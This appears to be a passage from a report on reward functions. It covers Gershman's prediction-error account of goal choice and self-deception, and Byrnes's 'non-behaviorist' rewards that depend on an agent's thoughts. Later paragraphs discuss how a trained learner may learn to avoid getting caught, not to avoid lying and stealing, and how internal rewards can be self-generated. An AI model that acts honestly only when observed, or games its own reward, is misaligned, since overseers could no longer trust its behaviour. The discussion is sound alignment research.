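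| Impossible, and known to be | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gershman's agent chooses the second goal until its estimate is correct, whereas an agent that maximised value would always choose the first.

Gershman argues that this also protects the agent from self-deception. If the agent rewarded itself in every state, it would soon expect the reward, and the prediction errors would disappear. But before the estimate caught up, the error would be very large. With γ = 0.9, constant reward is worth 10, so an agent that expected 0 would at first prefer self-deception to any goal in the table. Rewarding only one state excludes this option, but Gershman wants to allow more general reward functions.

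Gershman also considers a mixture, αV_g + (1 − α)U_g, so that an agent with nothing left to learn still prefers better outcomes. Once the agent expects constant reward, the mixture equals 10α, or 2 if α is 0.2, so some attraction to self-deception remains. He suggests that people may differ in α, and that this could determine how susceptible they are to self-deception.

Much of the evidence comes from earlier studies of people and animals. In one experiment, children had to fetch a pencil from a wall. Some pencils were easy to reach and others required a jump. Most children took an easy one when told to get a pencil, but they tended to jump when invited to make a game of it. Gershman interprets this as choosing a goal with a less predictable result and then pursuing it efficiently. People also prefer payments that rise over time, even when they add up to less, which fits an agent that values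 improvement.

Other findings fit the theory less directly. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing, which Gershman explains by assuming that people overestimate their prospects. Pigeons will give up food to find out sooner whether more is coming, and here he assumes that they underestimate their prospects. Testing the theory properly would require measuring these estimates separately. He leaves this quantitative test to future research, along with the question of how well the method would work in a large set of goals.

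### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Most of the rewards in this report depend on states, observations or actions. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what happens inside the agent. Curiosity rewards are an example, since they depend on the agent's predictions, and Byrnes thinks human social instincts work this way too.

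A non-behaviorist reward can arrive without any new observation. Suppose an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment. The listener feels good at that moment, although only their understanding has changed. A history-based reward could be high at that moment only if its formula already specified how to interpret the remark. A non-behaviorist reward can use the interpretation the listener has worked out.

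Byrnes's spider example shows why this could be useful. Evolution could build a reward function that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider nearby but out of sight. If the reward depended only on the image, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn to do so. If the reward also responds to the thought of a spider, closing their eyes doesn't help. The reward for believing that the floor is clean, discussed in the previous section, works similarly.

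The reward becomes r(h, z), where h is the history and z is the agent's internal condition. If h determined z in a known way, this would be another history-based reward, though perhaps one that no designer could write out. But two agents with the same history may have learned different concepts or made different random choices while thinking, so they can have different thoughts and receive different rewards. A utility function over histories would have to assign them the same utility.

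Byrnes hopes rewards of this kind can address a problem in AI training. A learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying and stealing from a penalty for getting caught, so it may learn to avoid getting caught. He argues that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually have this effect on a capable enough agent. His definition of "behaviorist" includes rewards on the full state of the world, and a perfect reward of that kind would also penalise undetected theft. The argument therefore depends on the reward function missing some of what the agent does, which is likely for any reward based on limited observations.

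A reward function that reads the agent's thoughts could detect a plan that its behaviour does not reveal, but it also gives the agent another way to produce reward. Byrnes thinks people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, when they imagine how a friend or an idol would see them. Each time, they get a faint version of the reward for real approval, which they feel as pride. An agent with such a reward function doesn't need a switch or photograph, because it can change the reward function's input by directing its attention.
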